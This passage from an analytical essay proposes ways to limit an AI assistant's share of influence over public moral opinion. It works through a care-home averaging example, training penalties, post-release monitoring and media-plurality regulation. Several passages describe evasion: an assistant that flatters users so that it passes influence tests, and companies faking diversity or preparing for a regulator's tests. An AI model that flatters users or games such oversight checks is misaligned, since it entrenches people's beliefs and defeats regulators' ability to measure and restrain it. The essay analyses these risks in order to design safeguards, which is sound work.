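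A developer would use the conditions to judge and restrain an AI system. The conditions don't imply that anyone should silence a popular priest. If one human source already dominates a town, the town doesn't meet the conditions, so its present values are a poor baseline. An assistant that gave residents a wider range of sources could bring the town closer to meeting the conditions.

### A small shift with a large share

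A cap on share restricts something different from a limit on change. In the averaging model of residents and one assistant, the assistant eventually moves the residents by

influence weight × starting distance between the assistant and the residents

A limit on change restricts this product, whereas the share condition restricts only the weight. This matters because the assistant's maker can change the distance at any time by retraining the assistant to hold another view.

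Suppose residents rate their approval of care homes at 50 out of 100 on average and would stay there without the assistant. The assistant starts at 54. Each resident gives the assistant's rating a weight of 5 per cent when updating her own, and the assistant gives the residents' average the same weight, so the assistant's influence weight is 50 per cent. The residents move slowly from 50 towards 52. Suppose a regulator lets the residents' average differ by up to 3 points from what it would have been without the assistant, lets these gaps add up to at most 10 points over ten rounds, and caps the assistant's influence weight at 20 per cent.

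| Test | Limit | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gap from the reference course | 3 points | Never reaches 2 points | Pass |
| Sum of the gaps over ten rounds | 10 | 8.3 | Pass |
| Assistant's influence weight | 20% | 50% | Fail |

The shift is small only because the assistant started close to the residents. Once everyone has settled at 52, the assistant's maker might retrain it to rate care homes at 100. The residents would then drift towards 76, even though their trust in the assistant had not changed. A regulator who checked only for change would find nothing wrong until after the retraining. The residents would exceed the 3-point limit after one round, when they reached 54.4. Whether that was soon enough would depend on how quickly anyone could act.

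Conversely, an assistant can satisfy the share cap but break the limit on change. One with a weight of 10 per cent that starts at 100 would eventually move the residents from 50 to 55. People who disagreed could still prevail, and the change might be quite acceptable, for instance if the assistant were the first source to explain that the homes had become much safer. But a source with a 20 per cent weight and an extreme position can move a population by 10 points, so a cautious designer would probably want both limits.

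In the model, the assistant would also come under the cap if residents trusted it less or if it responded more to them. At a 20 per cent cap, it has to give the population at least four times the weight that each resident gives to it. If residents still give it 5 per cent of their trust, it must give them at least 20 per cent. Responding more to residents risks the double counting that Qiu and colleagues described, so a developer needs to know where the recorded opinions came from.

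### Three uses

Developers learn what people value from ratings, surveys and writing, and the baseline could help them decide how much weight to give each record. Suppose 600 residents of the town approve of care homes and 400 disapprove, and the assistant supplied half the influence on the views of 300 approvers and 40 disapprovers. A developer training the next version could give each of those people's records half weight. That leaves the equivalent of 450 approvers and 380 disapprovers, so approval falls from 60 per cent to about 54 per cent.

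The developer would have to apply the discount whichever way the opinion pointed, or it could use the discount to choose the answer. Some residents would still find it insulting, since they hold their views as sincerely as anyone. Their complaint is reasonable if the discount affects their own lives. A daughter who asks for help finding a care home should get that help, however she came to want one. The developer should apply the discount only when estimating what the population values, because giving her view full weight there might count the assistant's influence twice.

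During training, a developer could subtract a penalty when a system's weight exceeds the cap:

score = usefulness − λ × (influence weight − cap)

The penalty applies only above the cap, and λ sets how severe it is. To estimate the weight, the developer could simulate a population with several sources, change the assistant's starting position, and see how far the population's final opinion moves. In the earlier example, moving the assistant's starting position from 54 to 64 moves the final opinion from 52 to 57, so the assistant's weight is one half. The estimate would depend on how well the simulated people resembled real ones, which was also the main uncertainty in the 2022 recommender study.

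A penalty on influence could easily produce a vague assistant, because vague advice has little influence. It could also favour flattery. An assistant that echoes each user causes little change and has little weight of its own, so it might pass both the limit on change and the share cap. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, warn that such assistants could harden people's existing beliefs. They cite OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025, after users complained that the model had become too agreeable. The opposition condition is the one that addresses flattery. A developer could train for it by rewarding an assistant for telling a daughter what a nurse, her brother or the old priest might say against her plan.

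After release, the same conditions could guide monitoring. Researchers could ask a sample of residents about all their sources, put a fixed set of moral questions to those sources to see how their leanings correlate, and record how many people try to leave an assistant and what stops them. If the release were staggered, they could also compare towns that got a new version months apart. If residents' views shifted together in the early towns, then shifted the same way in the later towns once the new version arrived there, the assistant would be the likely cause.

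### Whether anyone could apply the baseline

All of these uses require attributing part of a change to one source, but causes cannot always be separated. Suppose the cannery's shifts and the television drama together moved the town by 20 points, but neither would have had any effect alone. Removing either one removes the whole change, so each seems responsible for all 20 points. The Shapley value, a convention from game theory, averages a source's contribution over every order in which the sources could have arrived, which gives each source 10 points here. This division is fair in a mathematical sense, but it does not show how much of the change each source really caused.

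A developer can avoid part of this difficulty by using experiments to estimate how much opinion would move if its assistant changed, rather than asking who caused past shifts in opinion. Kanwal and Tran cite a study in which randomly chosen people stopped using Facebook before the 2018 American elections. Those people consumed less news, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. An equivalent study of assistants would need to withdraw them from whole communities, because someone who stops using one still talks to neighbours who have not. Varying an assistant's moral outlook would be more informative, but it would mean experimenting on people's values, which would require their consent.

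An assistant talking with one daughter cannot observe its share of influence across the population, or even know whether it is her only adviser or one of many. Its developer knows about its own users, but not about the rest of their lives. The best reply is that the cap should apply to the developer, while the assistant follows habits that keep its share down in any population, such as suggesting other people to ask and not volunteering a verdict on what she owes her father. Outsiders can measure the share. The Competition and Markets Authority's estimates in the Fox and Sky case came from interviews with 2,894 British residents about where they got their news, so the regulator did not have to rely on either company's records. A similar survey could cover the influence of priests and chatbots, though people may not remember who persuaded them.

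A company could also fake variety by selling one model under ten names, or by having its assistant add a feeble counterargument to every answer. Either tactic would score well on a measure of output alone. In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) proposes a diversity index that divides the Shannon entropy of AI-generated culture by the entropy of the human culture around it, with a maximum score of 1. An assistant that switched between value systems at random could score 1 while giving users no coherent view to weigh.

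The share condition is harder to get around because it counts ten brands with one owner as a single group. A regulator could look for undeclared groups by checking which brands' answers all change in the same week. Companies could try to meet the opposition condition with weak counterarguments, so a regulator would have to test whether the opposing case persuades real people. Companies would still have an incentive to prepare for these tests, so the regulator would need to change the questions often and keep them secret beforehand.

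The cap is a value judgement, because nothing in the averaging model makes 20 per cent better than 10 or 35. The same objection applies to Kanwal and Tran's budget and maximum gap, and they acknowledge that such numbers involve normative commitments. A defender can reply that any baseline has to set some limit, and that people who disagree about care homes may still agree that no company should have half the influence on the town's opinion of them. Precedents could help in choosing the cap. British regulators objected to a company that would have had roughly 10 per cent of the country's news attention, though attention is not the same as influence weight.

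An assistant may already have influenced what the public thinks of assistants, which complicates the natural choice of letting the public set the cap. Sahoo calls a related difficulty the reflexivity problem. Culture shapes the preferences people use to judge culture, so they may not experience a harmful change as a loss. Sahoo proposes that citizens set the rules before a new kind of system arrives. That works for new systems but comes too late for the ones people already use. The discount on recorded opinions might help there, but applying it to citizens' votes on the cap would be hard to defend in a democracy.

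Finally, a developer that measured its own influence would benefit from a low estimate. Publishing the method would not be enough, because the company would still choose the simulated population, the questions and the definition of a group. Outside researchers could run the population survey without the company's help, but they would need its cooperation for experiments with different versions of a model. A regulator could require that cooperation from companies above a certain share of attention. The arrangement would still depend on a regulator that the company could not influence, and a town council that drafts its letters with the company's assistant may not meet that condition.

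### Rules that could enforce dispersion

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues consider the argument, which they associate with Hayek, that no enforcement is necessary because societies will adapt to AI through new customs and institutions, as they did to the printing press and the internet. They reply that such adjustments used to take decades, while societies have only years to adjust to AI. Their reply is plausible and gives a reason to act early, but it doesn't show which rules would work.

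Media-plurality law is the closest existing model. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay supports reviewing media mergers for their effect on prices, then separately for their effect on plurality if attention share passes a threshold. In the essay's hypothetical country, a television channel with half of all attention wants to buy a website with 6.25 per cent. As with Fox and Sky, the deal would probably pass the price review, but in the plurality review regulators would consider the combined share of 56.25 per cent.

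The essay also explains why the number of independent owners matters. A politician who wants to suppress a damaging story must pay each outlet for the scoop it gives up, so the total bribe grows with the number of outlets. The argument applies fairly well to AI assistants, since a government that wanted every chatbot to avoid a subject would find it easier to pressure two companies than twenty.

The British authority considered independence as well as size, much as the four conditions would require. The BBC and the news provider ITN would each have kept a larger share than the merged Fox and Sky, but the authority noted that the BBC's funding and governance require impartiality and that the three channels behind ITN's share had separate editorial control. The weakness of relying on merger review is that a company whose assistant wins half the country's attention without buying another company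 would never trigger one.

Sahoo's Cultural Pluralistic Governance Framework would act on a system's growth as well. Its first tier is an index with four parts, each between 0 and 1:

- *production*, the share of attention that goes to culture made mainly by people
- *selection*, the share of decisions about what to show people that humans make or meaningfully oversee
- *participation*, the share of social time that people spend with one another and not with AI
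- *diversity*, the ratio of entropies described above

In the second tier, citizens chosen by lot from different cultural communities set the weights of the index's four parts and issue binding mandates. The third tier turns the mandates into standards for AI systems, and the fourth coordinates them between countries. If any part of the index falls by more than a set number of points within twelve months, this triggers a review in which the company has to prove its case. New kinds of cultural AI would need approval before release.

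The framework is more democratic than a merger review and covers more than news, but its baseline is human culture rather than dispersed influence. A culture in which one human broadcaster had everybody's attention would get a perfect production score, while one produced by a thousand independent AI systems that argued with one another would score badly. The twelve-month trigger could also miss slow change. With a threshold of 5 points, a part of the index could fall by 4 points a year for ten years without setting it off, although the framework's fixed warning levels might catch the decline.

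Another problem with measuring AI diversity as a ratio to present human culture is that the score rises when people become more alike. If AI output has an entropy of 1 and human culture has an entropy of 2, the diversity score is 0.5. If human entropy then falls to 1, the score rises to 1 although the AI systems have not changed. Sahoo acknowledges that citizens would have to reset the minimum score if human diversity declined. The proposal comes from a workshop paper, and no government has tried it. Its formal guarantees assume that the measurements are accurate and that somebody enforces the rules.

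AI developers write documents, usually called constitutions or model specifications, that define how a model may behave and which values it should follow. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues are concerned more with who controls these documents than with their wording. A company writes its document alone, and every government that buys the model takes on some of the company's judgements about what is reasonable to say or refuse. They compare this with dependence on the SWIFT payment network, where power comes from the ability to cut a country off. An AI supplier can also affect how officials reason while the service is running normally.

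Promising balance within each conversation would do little about this. An assistant could give every daughter a fair account of both sides and still become the only place where the town looked for one. Everyone would then share the developer's idea of what the two sides are, and the brothers might never come up. A commitment to address dispersion would have to cover influence across the whole population. The developer could agree to publish outside estimates of its share, let users take their records to a rival, and accept a limit on how many public services rely on its model.

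Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend that public institutions run several models side by side, compare their answers to identical questions, and build systems that let officials replace one supplier with another. An office could then drop a model much more easily than if it had built all its procedures around that model. Officials would get opposing views only if the models disagreed, and a council that bought the three models in *Deflecting the Value Compass* might still get only one side.
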